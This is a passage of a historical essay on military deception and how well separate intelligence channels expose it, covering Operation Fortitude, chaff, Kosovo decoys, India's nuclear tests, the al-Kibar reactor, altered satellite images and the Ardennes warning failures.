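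Leaks through diplomats were too unreliable in the south, so the Allies gave up on them. General Hans Cramer, a German prisoner in poor health who was being sent home through the Swedish Red Cross, was more useful. His escorts drove him to London past large concentrations of troops, tanks and aircraft. These were the real invasion forces in south-central England, but the escorts let him think he was in the southeast. He couldn't check, since the British had taken down the road signs in 1940. Donovan writes that Cramer then dined with Patton, heard guests let slip references to Calais, and reported it all to Hitler on his return.

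Cramer was loyal to Germany and had seen a real army. Britain could not control what he would tell Hitler, but it had misled him about the one detail that mattered, where he had seen it.

The bombing of northern France had a similar effect. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, noted on May 29 that twice as many bombs had fallen around Calais as around Normandy, and took this as a reason to expect the main attack at Calais. His information about the bombs came from his own side and was correct, but the Allies had chosen the targets partly to make him expect an attack there.

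### How far Berlin believed it

At least 62 of Garbo's reports appear in the German high command's intelligence summaries. Ricklefs adds that Rundstedt cited them in accounts of his meetings with Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the high command. The reports therefore reached senior officers, but this evidence doesn't establish how many of them changed anyone's mind. Staff can copy a report into a summary because it is new or because it fits what everyone already thinks.

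Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, an online essay on wartime radio security, collects several historians' doubts. David Kenyon argues that the Abwehr's belief in an agent did not mean that Berlin shared it. The Abwehr did little analysis, and its outstations passed on any promising scrap to justify their salaries and expenses. Michael Howard similarly writes that officers in comfortable neutral cities such as Lisbon and Madrid felt they were earning their keep as long as they provided some kind of information. An officer in that position had little reason to investigate his best agent. The British could read the Abwehr's praise for Garbo in its messages, but that praise was partly for the officers who ran him.

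Roger Hesketh, who directed the controlled leaks at Eisenhower's headquarters, wrote the most authoritative account of the operation. He ended it by expressing astonishment that the men who ran Germany could be "so fatally misled on such slender evidence." He suggested that strategic deception works because it concerns places the enemy can seldom enter, and fear makes people accept what little information they get.

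The Germans could have tested Garbo without a second source. His message of June 8–9 took 122 minutes to send, while British agents in occupied Europe had orders to stay under five minutes so that direction-finders could not locate them. If the Abwehr had given a real spy a one-in-four chance of finishing such a broadcast without being caught, the broadcast would have multiplied the odds that Garbo was under British control by four, since a controlled agent would certainly have finished it. Thaddeus Holt notes that Garbo also used a 100-watt transmitter, although the Abwehr normally gave its agents in Britain low-power sets that were harder to detect.

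Garbo's controllers drew a different conclusion. According to David Kahn, the risk he seemed to be taking convinced them that the message was important, and they recommended him for the Iron Cross. According to Coldspur's research, the Radio Security Service had seen no sign of real German spies transmitting from Britain, so it had let its domestic direction-finding slacken and was slow to track down suspicious signals. A real spy might therefore have lasted longer than the historians assume, which partly excuses the controllers, although the Germans had no way of knowing this.

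### Decrypted messages as feedback

British codebreakers were reading German messages in the Enigma cipher, so the deceivers could check whether they controlled every German agent in Britain, which most deceivers have to guess. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, the decrypts proved that no unidentified German agents were operating there. The planners could move an imaginary division to Kent without worrying that a real spy would go and find no troops.

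The British could also see how the Germans were interpreting the reports. Tavares calls this a closed loop. If the Abwehr doubted a story, Garbo could disown it, and if the Abwehr believed it, the agents could develop it further. The questionnaires the Abwehr sent its agents also showed what it already knew and what it was worried about.

In the north, the Twenty Committee learned from decrypts that the Germans believed a full British army and an American corps were in Scotland. Garbo's network then reported that the British Fourth Army had its headquarters in Edinburgh, and other agents reported the American formations. A German analyst would have seen new sources confirm an earlier estimate, but that estimate had helped to produce their reports. This resembles the case of the two ships that passed one radar track back and forth, with confidence in the track rising each time. Here the British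 repeated the estimate deliberately, and even a perfect German record of who had reported what would not have revealed the repetition, because the British had learned of the estimate by breaking German codes.

MacKrell (1996), in *Contemplating the Counterfactual*, uses Fortitude South to illustrate Jones's Lemma, and stresses that the Allies managed the whole set of German channels. They stopped almost all German air reconnaissance beyond the coast, left other channels working so that the story could get through, and took over the agents. They bombed some German listening stations and deliberately spared others. Donovan's three independent sources were therefore agents run by Britain, radio traffic partly written by Britain, and photographs of places that Allied fighters had let German aircraft reach. German agencies collected and processed these separately, but the same Allied planners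 had arranged what each agency received.

### What the Allies did not control

Some German evidence did not depend on the deceivers. Donovan recounts that Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the coastal defenses in northern France, concluded in late May that the Allies would land in Normandy. Part of his reasoning was tactical, since the Calais coast had strong defenses and Normandy had weak ones. He had also noticed that Allied fighters sometimes let German reconnaissance aircraft over southeastern England but drove them off fiercely when they approached the south. The British could decide what each aircraft photographed, but Rommel could still ask why some flights got through and others did not. He asked his superiors to move armored divisions up to support Normandy, but they refused.

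The Germans obtained two much better pieces of evidence within two days of the landings. *The V Corps Lodgment*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, reports that on the evening of June 6 a German regiment found the field order of the American VII Corps in a boat that had drifted ashore at the mouth of the Vire. The next evening the Germans took a copy of the V Corps order from the body of an American officer at Vierville. Together the documents gave them the entire American scheme of maneuver for the first phase of the invasion and a list of the units taking part.

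General Friedrich Dollmann, whose Seventh Army was defending Normandy, concluded that the Allies were committing too much there to attempt a second major landing. Rundstedt was inclined to agree. Hitler and the high command thought the evidence inconclusive, because they had no British plans and believed that a large Allied force was still waiting in England. The official history mentions no suspicion that the papers had been planted, although the Allies had planted false documents in 1943 on a corpse they let wash ashore, to suggest an invasion of Sardinia.

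Hitler wrongly took the captured orders to describe the first of two landings, but his reading was not absurd. The orders named Cherbourg and St. Lô as objectives, which they would have done whether or not a second landing was planned. Only the size of the force committed to Normandy favored one explanation over the other, and judging that required knowing how many divisions the Allies had left. The agents had been giving the Germans false figures for those divisions for months, so Fortitude didn't need to discredit the orders.

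The high command's mistake also did the Germans less harm on the battlefield than one might expect. The official history argues that even complete knowledge of American intentions could not have changed how they fought. Rommel worried most about a British breakout at Caen, so he was not free to concentrate his forces against the Americans, and air attacks delayed his reserves so badly that commanders used them to plug gaps as they arrived. The important decision was whether to release the Fifteenth Army, which was guarding the coast around Calais, and the captured orders were relevant to that decision only through Dollmann's inference.

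The Germans disproved a false report inside France more quickly because they could check it in person, which they could not do for FUSAG in Kent. On the morning of June 7, Rommel heard of large airborne landings near Coutances, on the west side of the Cherbourg peninsula, and ordered two divisions to move against them. By the following morning, the general in charge of the counterattack had personally confirmed that the reports were baseless, and his troops turned toward St. Lô.

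Germany also had sources in Stockholm that Britain didn't run. Tavares recounts that Karl-Heinz Kraemer, an Abwehr agent there known as Josephine, reached the same conclusion as Garbo at about the same time, citing friends in the Swedish military. August Finke, who worked for a rival German service, predicted landings in Norway and Denmark within days. Tavares treats these reports as independent corroboration and credits them with part of the effect on Hitler, yet he also attributes the whole effect to the trust Garbo had earned. If all three reports reached Berlin before Hitler canceled the orders, their influence is hard to separate.

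All three predictions of a further landing were false, and Britain had written only one. Josephine may have picked up what well-informed people in Stockholm expected, and many would have expected Calais. Britain also had some influence in the city. Donovan mentions a Swedish intelligence officer to whom the London deception staff fed information that reached a German spy. The fact that Britain didn't control Josephine was therefore a weak reason to believe him.

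### Calais before the deception

Hitler and Rundstedt had expected an attack at Calais before Fortitude encouraged them to, because Calais offered the shortest crossing, the best air cover, good harbors nearby and the most direct route to Germany. In late May, Hitler told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that the Allies had more than ninety divisions in Britain and that, after feints elsewhere, their main attack would come across the Strait of Dover. The Allies decrypted Oshima's report, which was excellent evidence of what Hitler believed, but they could not tell from it how much of that belief Fortitude had caused.

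Hitler's defense of Calais does little to show whether the deception influenced him, because he would probably have defended it either way. Suppose he already thought Calais four times as likely as Normandy to be the landing site. If the deception had no effect on him, he would still be 80% sure of Calais. If it provided evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, he would be 94% sure.

After the Allies landed in Normandy on June 6, anyone who still predicted a larger attack at Calais had to believe that the Allies had enough troops for it. The false divisions made that easier to believe. Tavares gives the Abwehr's estimate of the divisions in Britain as 55 in January 1944 and 79 in May, when the true numbers were 37 and 52. Both estimates were about 50% too high. By June 1 the German estimate had risen to the equivalent of 85 divisions.

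Even an accurate count of Allied divisions would not have ruled out a second landing. About eight divisions landed on June 6, which left more than forty in Britain by Tavares's May figure. Shipping was a tighter limit than troops. In an assessment of May 8, Rundstedt estimated that the landing shipping the Germans had observed could carry 12 or 13 divisions, without their heavy equipment, over a fairly short distance. He then raised the likely first wave to at least 20 divisions because he assumed there was more shipping in ports that German aircraft had not covered. The deceivers had put nothing in those ports for him to see. They had kept his aircraft away, and he inferred the additional shipping from his own estimate of Allied strength.

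The German commanders in France changed their minds before Hitler did. By about June 20, Rundstedt had concluded that Normandy was the main Allied effort and asked for most of the Fifteenth Army's divisions. The high command refused. On July 8, Hitler still told his commanders that a second landing in the Fifteenth Army's sector was probable. Ricklefs dates the release of part of that army to July 28.

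Tavares counts seven divisions that Germany held back from Normandy to defend Calais. A report from the Allied command, reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, attributes the German defeat chiefly to a lack of infantry and calls the threat to Calais decisive in causing that shortage. The Allied commander had ordered the deception, so he was not a neutral judge of its value, but he was right that the Fifteenth Army had mostly stayed where it was. Hitler had feared an attack on that coast long before the Allies invented the army, so it is unknown how many of the divisions would have stayed without the deception.

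### The garrison in Norway

Fortitude North's cover story was that the British Fourth Army would invade Norway from Scotland, landing at Stavanger and Narvik. The army was a mixture of real and imaginary units, and Donovan puts its supposed strength at more than 250,000 men. Brutus described its badges, and Garbo's sub-agents reported that a Scottish division was training with crampons. The Allies also pressed neutral Sweden to let Allied aircraft refuel at its airfields and to admit British transport experts. They drove up the price of Norwegian securities on the Stockholm market to suggest that investors expected Norway's liberation.

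A radio network simulated the army's traffic from March 22, but it may have had hardly any listeners. German radio reconnaissance units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Russians, so Tavares concludes that some of the intended audience was not listening. Hesketh found no evidence that either radio or visual deception contributed anything in the north. Donovan notes that a German fighter strafed Edinburgh Castle, the army's supposed headquarters, three days after the transmissions began, but allows that this may have been a coincidence.

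The plan would have looked successful from London. The Abwehr sent its agents anxious questions about landings in Denmark and southern Sweden. The German garrison, which included as many as 13 army divisions by late spring, stayed in Norway. Donovan calls the operation a complete success in tying down 27 divisions in Norway and Denmark.

But Donovan also explains why Hitler might have kept them there without any deception. Hitler had read an essay by a German admiral that blamed defeat in the First World War on Britain's control of the North Sea, and had become obsessed with holding Scandinavia. After the war, his operations chief, General Alfred Jodl, told interrogators that Hitler had always feared an invasion there. Jodl said Germany had 250,000 troops in Norway, 150,000 of them as insurance against an Allied attack.

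If Hitler would have kept the garrison in Norway anyway, the troops were almost as likely to stay if Fortitude North failed as if it worked. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so their staying is weak evidence that the deception worked, however reliably the codebreakers could confirm that they had not moved. Tavares, more cautious than Donovan, calls the operation at least a partial success but grants that the deception alone may not have kept the troops in place.

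### Control and the number of channels

Fortitude targeted human and technical channels at once, but most of the German evidence for the false story came from one group of planners. The case is therefore weak evidence that agreement between human and technical sources offers little protection. It is a better test of what happens when a deceiver controls the channels than of how many channels a defender needs. Even on the question of control, no one can tell whether the agents would have succeeded by themselves, because they were so much more effective than the dummies, and apparently than the radio.

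Fortitude is also not a fair test of the advice to keep sources apart. The Abwehr, the army's western intelligence branch and the SS intelligence service were rivals, and Tavares describes their reports as often duplicated and contradictory, with no central office to sort them out. Germany thus had separate organizations but lacked the later comparison of their reports that is supposed to make separation useful. A central office might have asked, as Rommel did, why fighters guarded one stretch of coast so much more fiercely than another. But it would also have received many reports from Garbo and Brutus that agreed with each other.

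A more direct test of whether the number of channels matters would be a case in which the deceiver could write the agents' reports but could not keep the other side's cameras or radar away from the place those reports described.

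## Decoys and concealment aimed at radar and overhead cameras

The planners of Fortitude had to mislead agents, radio listeners and pilots at the same time, and dummy landing craft were a minor part of their work. Many deceivers concentrate on a single kind of instrument. They build wooden guns for bomber pilots to see, for example, or move equipment at night to hide it from satellites. These cases are a better test of corroboration than Fortitude, because the deceiver often has little control over what a different channel picks up.

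### Metal strips over Hamburg

On the night of July 24, 1943, 791 British bombers set out for Hamburg. As they approached, every minute each crew dropped a bundle of about 2,000 paper strips backed with aluminum foil. The British code-named the strips Window, and they are now called chaff.

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. A metal strip about half as long as the radio wave gives an unusually strong echo for its size. Germany's Würzburg radars, which aimed anti-aircraft guns and guided night fighters from the ground, used a wavelength of about 53 centimeters, so the British cut their strips to about 27 centimeters. A falling bundle produced an echo like a bomber's for several minutes, and thousands of bundles filled the screens.

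The Germans had several kinds of radar around Hamburg, but the sets that aimed guns, those that guided fighters and those inside the fighters all used similar wavelengths, so strips of one length disrupted all three. Jones had this weakness in mind when he wrote that the strips worked best against radar on a single frequency. The strips had much less effect on the long-range Freya radars, which used a wavelength of about 2.4 meters. The Freya sets could still warn of a raid, but they were too imprecise to aim a gun.

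The British lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5% of the force, compared with about 6% on earlier raids against the city. Window failed as a deception almost immediately, because German operators realized that no air force had that many bombers and that most of the echoes were false. It was still effective as denial, because knowing this did not help the operators find the real bombers.

The Germans needed a way to find the bombers that the strips did not affect, and the quickest was eyesight. Within weeks the Luftwaffe was regularly sending single-engine fighters over burning cities, where pilots looked for bombers against the fires and searchlights. On August 23 the British lost 56 of 727 aircraft over Berlin, nearly 8%. The fighter pilots' eyesight explains only part of the increase in losses, because the flight to Berlin was longer and more dangerous than the flight to Hamburg.

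German engineers also modified the Würzburgs to separate echoes by speed, because the strips slow down and drift with the wind soon after release. This made the existing channel finer, as Jones advised, without adding a new one. By early 1944 many night fighters carried a new radar, the SN-2, which the short strips hardly affected because its wavelength was more than three meters. That advantage lasted until July 1944, when a German crew mistakenly landed in England with an SN-2 on board and the British began dropping longer strips.

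### Counting tanks in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces hid their armor under trees and between houses and put out decoys. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes dummy weapons made of logs on truck wheels and a false bridge made of plastic sheeting.

Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft, recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that pilots had trouble telling decoys from real vehicles because Serbian air defenses kept them above 10,000 feet. Pilots often bombed whatever they found without trying to tell the difference, and if a target disappeared when they hit it, they concluded that it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this as sensible when bombs are plentiful and targets are rare. A decoy that wasted one NATO bomb might not have changed any commander's view of the Serbian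 army, unless somebody recorded the hit as a tank.

How often that happened is still in dispute, because the counts of damaged equipment differ enormously:

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
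| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's September figures came from a review of almost 2,000 pilot reports of strikes on mobile targets. The reviewers accepted a report only if a second source supported it, which ruled out about half. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), a defense of the count by Air Force consultant Rebecca Grant, mentions 15 types of second source, including cockpit video, later photographs, statements from forward air controllers and ground inspections.

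The Independent published the reviewers' breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Inspectors confirmed 26 by finding wrecks, and multiple sources supported another 67, giving the 93 in the table. Of the rest, 60 were impossible to confirm, 19 were duplicates and nine had hit decoys.

Requiring a second source helps catch cases where a pilot missed or misremembered, but it does much less to identify a convincing decoy. The pilot sees a tank, the cockpit camera records the same shape from the same height, and the next day's photograph shows that the shape has gone. A wooden tank could produce all the same evidence. The sources all indicate that a bomb hit something, but their likelihood ratio for a real tank over a good decoy is close to 1. A report from someone who had stood next to the target would be much better evidence. The reliability of the 67 therefore depends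 on how many had support from the ground, which a requirement for any two sources did not guarantee.

The inspectors visited 429 places in July and found few wrecks. NATO said the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away, as armies usually do. Grant adds that the Serbs had until June 20 to leave and used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, disputes this, reporting that the Serbs had few heavy transporters, that the inspectors found no drag marks, and that the departing units looked combat effective and had plenty of undamaged equipment. After a B-52 raid near Mount Pastrik, a pilot said that quite a few vehicles had been destroyed, but the inspectors found no wrecks there, nor any fragments, which are harder to tow away.

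Annual arms control declarations offer another check, because Yugoslavia had to report its total holdings to its neighbors. It declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a loss of nine. RAND warns that Yugoslavia may have misreported and that holdings can change for other reasons. The declarations also fit poorly with the 26 wrecks, since they show a loss of only one self-propelled gun besides the nine tanks. They are still evidence against very large losses, and they did not depend on any NATO sensor. Newsweek's figures are also open to question, because *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that they came from a working draft by one part of the inspection team.

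Barry, a Newsweek reporter, and Aubin, a critic of his article, argued in print about whether the tank count mattered. Aubin thought it irrelevant because NATO had won. Barry replied that if aircraft were bad at finding scattered vehicles, the Air Force should admit it. Haun also calls the count a poor measure, because a tank that stays hidden for fear of bombs is out of the fighting too. The count is still useful as a test of corroboration, because it compares what overhead sources reported with what people found on the ground. The inspectors chose the sites from pilots' reports, not because anyone suspected deception there.

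RAND's conclusion that the Serbs had few vehicles destroyed outright seems right, but it does not establish how much the decoys contributed. NATO counted only 25 decoys in 1,102 validated strikes. Misses, duplicate reports and light damage can account for much of the remaining gap between strikes and destroyed vehicles.

### An empty barn

Overhead sources corrected an error in one of Haun's own strikes and shared an error in another. In the first case, on April 8, an airborne radar detected a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina. The radar could detect movement but could not distinguish a gun from a tractor. Haun flew over and saw that the convoy was made up of refugees, and this second source corrected the mistake in time to prevent an attack on them. A drone's camera then found three armored vehicles nearby, and he destroyed a self-propelled gun with a missile. When he visited the village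 in 2010, witnesses confirmed what he had reported.

On May 12 he bombed a long metal barn. Intelligence reports had placed Serbian tanks in the village, fresh earth banks nearby looked like tank positions, and heavy vehicle tracks led to the door. The day before, a drone had seen the Serbs hide 20 vehicles in a similar building elsewhere. The barn even burned with the same yellowish-green smoke as that building.

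Eleven years later the farmer's family told Haun that the tanks had left the day before the attack. The barn had contained a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. No one had staged anything, and every sign had been accurate. But the reports, the banks and the tracks all came from tanks that had been there earlier, and none could show whether the tanks were still inside.

### India's nuclear tests

In December 1995, American analysts saw in satellite pictures that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador demanded that India stop. When Indian officials asked why the United States thought they were planning a test, he showed them pictures of the vehicles and test equipment. India suspended its preparations. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) says the meeting gave India an excellent understanding of the signs American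 analysts looked for. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, says only that the protest may have given India some insight into American capabilities.

India tried to avoid those signs when it prepared its next tests, in 1998. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking places at dawn, so that an analyst comparing daytime pictures would see no change. They hid the shafts under camouflage nets and the cables under sand and local plants. Visiting scientists wore military fatigues to look like the usual maintenance troops.

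The planners protected other channels mainly by keeping information out of them. They hid the decision even from senior cabinet ministers, and people at the range used code words such as "White House" for a shaft. They also created a distraction at Chandipur, a missile range more than a thousand miles away. India prepared to test a short-range anti-aircraft missile there but moved in extra equipment to suggest a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that the United States watched closely.

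On May 11, 1998, India set off three nearly simultaneous nuclear explosions, and seismic stations detected them first. India could not hide the ground tremors, but they came too late to serve as a warning.

It is uncertain how much the camouflage contributed to the surprise. Clark cites press reports that American satellites concentrated on Chandipur and took few or no pictures of Pokhran. But the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, writes that satellite pictures could have given early warning if someone had analyzed them in time. Both accounts could be partly true. The United States needed better coverage or another source if it had no useful pictures, but more analysts if it had useful pictures that nobody had examined.

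Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA's director, said publicly that the agencies collected far more imagery than they could read. The problem dated back at least to India's first nuclear test in 1974. A post-mortem on that test, published by the Wilson Center, found that offices had specifically requested satellite photographs but never asked the interpreters to examine them.

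The party that won India's 1998 election had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" in its manifesto, an uncontrolled source that anyone could read. Indian officials then assured American officials that they would do nothing hasty. Best argues that analysts discounted the possibility of a test because it seemed irrational to them. Analysts could not have learned the date from the manifesto, but it was a good reason to look harder at Pokhran.

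### The building at al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a large, plain building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials explained that they thought it was a nuclear reactor, and the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), shows how much each kind of evidence contributed to that conclusion.

The first evidence was information the United States had from 2001 onward about contacts between senior Syrians and North Koreans who worked on nuclear projects. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear-related. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite pictures of the area and found the building, which was already complete on the outside.

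The pictures did not reveal the building's purpose. Analysts could see none of the obvious supporting equipment that a reactor normally has, such as a large electricity supply, ventilation and a cooling system. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The cooling water came through pipes in a canyon and went into an underground tank. The pictures showed little more than a large building in a remote place, in a region where other sources suggested a nuclear project.

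In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of ground-level photographs taken inside and outside the building over a period of time. Some showed the building before the false roof went on. Others showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged in a pattern similar to the one at Yongbyon.

The officials refused to say where the photographs came from, so analysts checked for forgery by comparing them with American satellite pictures. Following features from one photograph to the next, they could trace a crawl space to a wall, the wall to a window, and the window to a ventilation duct, then find the same duct coming out of the same window in a satellite picture. A forger would have had to match the details in those satellite pictures.

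Syria unintentionally provided a further check on the photographs when it blew up the remains of the building in October 2007. The heavy concrete structures left standing matched the position and shape of the reactor vessel and heat-exchanger rooms in a computer model that analysts had built from the photographs. A forger who had never been inside the building would have been very unlikely to predict their layout.

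Analysts used information about the North Koreans to decide where to point the cameras at al-Kibar, so the channels were not separate during collection. This does not weaken the match between the photographs, because the earlier information contained nothing about windows or ducts. The case is strong evidence for comparing human-level and overhead sources, although the disguise still worked for years. Construction began around 2001, and the decisive photographs arrived about six years later, when the reactor was within months of being able to start.

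Some questions remained after the photographs. The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the bombing, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping at that site, though their confidence rose afterwards. They had low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons, because they had found no plant in the area to extract it from used fuel and no work on a bomb.

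One official emphasized that "low" described the amount of evidence, and that they still believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, cited "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Readers could easily have assumed that the photographs supported this judgment as strongly as they supported the existence of a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

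### Soviet bunkers and the value of an archive

The U.S. Air Force's Special Studies Group exposed the Soviet command bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo from overhead pictures alone, which is a counterexample to the claim that exposing deception takes a second channel. According to Bruce, the Soviets began building such sites in the late 1940s to protect their leadership and keep it in command during a nuclear war.

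A long series of photographs can partly substitute for a second channel. With ten years of photographs, analysts can check whether the traffic, spoil heaps and new vents fit the cover story at every stage of construction, whereas a single photograph only lets them check whether the site looks right on one day. The Soviets could choose what to show on any given day, but they could not alter pictures the United States already had.

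This method failed at al-Kibar because the only good older pictures analysts had showed the building already complete on the outside. A clear picture from before the false walls went up might have exposed the reactor without any evidence from the ground. At Pokhran, India defended against such comparisons by returning its equipment to the same parking places each morning. Crews at a desert test site have to keep this up only for a limited period, but those at a bunker complex may have to do so for decades.

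The Special Studies Group's persistence may deserve as much credit as the archive. Bruce writes that the group was the only part of American intelligence in those years that worked exclusively on deception, and other analysts presumably had access to many of the same pictures. Bruce wrote without access to classified records, so an intercept or an agent could have played some part that has never become public.

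A service with one good channel and a long archive therefore has a reasonable chance of exposing an elaborate construction project, but much less chance of exposing a decoy tank that stands in a field for two days.

### Decoys that nobody found

Every deception in this section is known because something eventually exposed it. India's nuclear explosions were bound to become public, and someone photographed the inside of the building at al-Kibar. If another country put a false roof on a similar building and nobody photographed the inside, analysts still have it listed as a warehouse or haven't listed it at all.

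For this reason, dividing the known exposures by the known decoys doesn't show how often a second channel exposes a decoy. Suppose an army builds 100 decoys, and a second channel covers 20 of them and exposes 15. If no other method exposes any, historians will know of only those 15. The true rate is 15% overall and 75% among the decoys the second channel covered, but the rate calculated from known decoys will be 100%.

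The Kosovo survey is better than most evidence in this respect because the inspectors tried to visit every site in the pilots' reports. But a wooden gun that burned completely might have left nothing to identify, and it could have entered the totals as an unconfirmed strike or even a validated one. The survey also did not cover real tanks that pilots mistook for decoys and left alone. Haun's visits in 2010 had a stronger bias because unexploded bombs kept him near the main roads, and the Serbs had put many of their decoys elsewhere.

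### Radar lenses, tires and edited pictures

Radar decoys have become cheap enough to use in large numbers. Russia sends Gerbera drones, made largely of foam and plywood, into Ukraine alongside its Shahed attack drones. Many carry a Luneburg lens, which gives a small drone the radar echo of a larger one. The lens is a layered plastic ball with a reflective back that focuses incoming radar waves and returns them toward the transmitter.

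On the night of September 9, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO sent fighters that included Dutch F-35s. People on the ground soon found the wreckage, much of it from unarmed Gerbera drones. Their inspection was quick and reliable, but it came after NATO had fired its missiles. An airborne camera might have identified the type earlier, but that would not have settled whether to shoot, because Russia puts explosives in some Gerberas.

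Other measures target image-recognition software. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tires covering the wings of Russian bombers. An American military technology official later explained that the tires make it harder for the software to identify an aircraft. A human analyst can still easily recognize the bomber. In Kosovo, by contrast, decoys fooled people who were looking from too far away.

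On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled in on trucks. Video from the drones showed tires on some of the bombers they hit. This is weak evidence about whether tires confuse targeting software, because human operators guided the drones through live video, with software only as an aid. Counting damage from above has also remained difficult since Kosovo. After this attack, Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

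A fabricated satellite picture requires no decoy, because the false information enters after the camera takes the picture. In July 2014, four days after a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, Russia's defense ministry published satellite pictures to support its claim that Ukraine was responsible. About ten months later, the research group Bellingcat compared them with commercial satellite pictures of the same places. Vegetation and other details showed that the Russian pictures were taken weeks before the dates the ministry gave.

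Image generators have made this kind of forgery easier. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the Tehran Times posted a picture that supposedly showed an American radar site in Qatar after an Iranian strike. Researchers traced it to a Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain from the previous year, which someone had altered with AI. The parked cars were in the same positions in both pictures.

The researchers exposed that forgery by comparing it with an older picture from the same kind of channel, as the Air Force group had done at Chekhov. A forger can avoid this kind of exposure by generating the whole scene, but the result must agree with other satellites' pictures of the same place. An intelligence service with its own satellite can check directly, but a service that downloads its pictures from a single supplier, or lets a program collect them from the internet, may have nothing to compare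 them with.

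## Separate streams that existed and did not correct the picture

Intelligence services have often held the contradicting evidence and still believed the wrong story, unlike the researchers who exposed the altered picture from Qatar. The evidence can fail to reach the people who need it, or reach them without changing their minds, and more channels would not fix either problem.

### The Ardennes, December 1944

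On December 16, 1944, German armies attacked through the Ardennes, a forested region of Belgium and Luxembourg. The American VIII Corps held about 85 miles of front there, roughly three times the normal length for its divisions. Hugh Cole's official Army history, reproduced in the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, describes a German cover story that was half true. The Germans massed tanks fairly openly near Cologne, as if to meet the Allied advance toward the Rhine, and invented an army of ten divisions there. They gathered their main force in the Eifel, the hills opposite the Ardennes, where they moved at night and kept newly arrived units off the radio. They told most of their own commanders the false story too.

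Cole thinks it is impossible to tell how much this deceived the Allies, who already expected the Germans to fight hardest in the north. The concealment in the Eifel was also incomplete. Forrest Pogue, another Army historian, had an assistant collect the intelligence reports of every American unit from September 1 to the day of the attack. In *The Ardennes Campaign*, a talk at the National Security Agency, Pogue (1980) said that prisoners, patrols, aircraft and agents had together given a surprisingly good picture of the build-up.

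The staffs explained the signs away. When new German divisions appeared, the staffs assumed these were relieving others. When the Germans ordered strict fuel saving, the staffs concluded that they were running out, though they were saving fuel for the attack. Pogue blamed the staffs' dependence on Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted German messages. They believed that if an attack were coming, they would have learned of it from Ultra.

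How much Ultra's silence was worth depended on how likely it was to reveal an offensive. Suppose it would do so 90% of the time. Silence would then be ten times less probable before an attack than in a quiet period, which is good evidence that no attack is coming. If the Germans switch to telephone lines and the chance of detection falls to 10%, silence has a probability of 90% before an attack and tells the staff almost nothing. (The figures are invented.)

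The Allies had some reason to know that the chance had fallen. Codebreakers read the main German army key in the west on only three occasions in November, according to siginthistorian (2025) in *Records and Memory*, a blog by a former historian of the British signals intelligence agency. The wartime analysts who recorded this wrote in 1945 that intelligence staffs should be told about such gaps. A commander who isn't told will assume there were no messages to read.

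Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, rejects the claim that Ultra dried up. He counts 29 decrypted messages, or groups of messages, about preparations for the offensive between September 18 and December 15. One reported radio silence in the Sixth Panzer Army, a familiar sign of a coming attack. The Japanese ambassador Oshima, whose earlier messages had shown the Allies that Hitler expected a landing at Calais, reported Hitler's plan for a large offensive in the west. On November 17, the staff of General Omar Bradley, whose 12th Army Group included the Ardennes, warned that the Germans could assemble two divisions close to the American lines undetected by any source.

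Van Doren's list makes it hard to accept Bradley's later explanation that his staff had been left without intercepts. The list is weaker evidence that the intercepts revealed the target, because most of his examples point to an offensive somewhere in the west. German reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings came closest to showing where. The staffs could have had all of this and still been reassured by the lack of an explicit order to attack.

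### Where the warnings stopped

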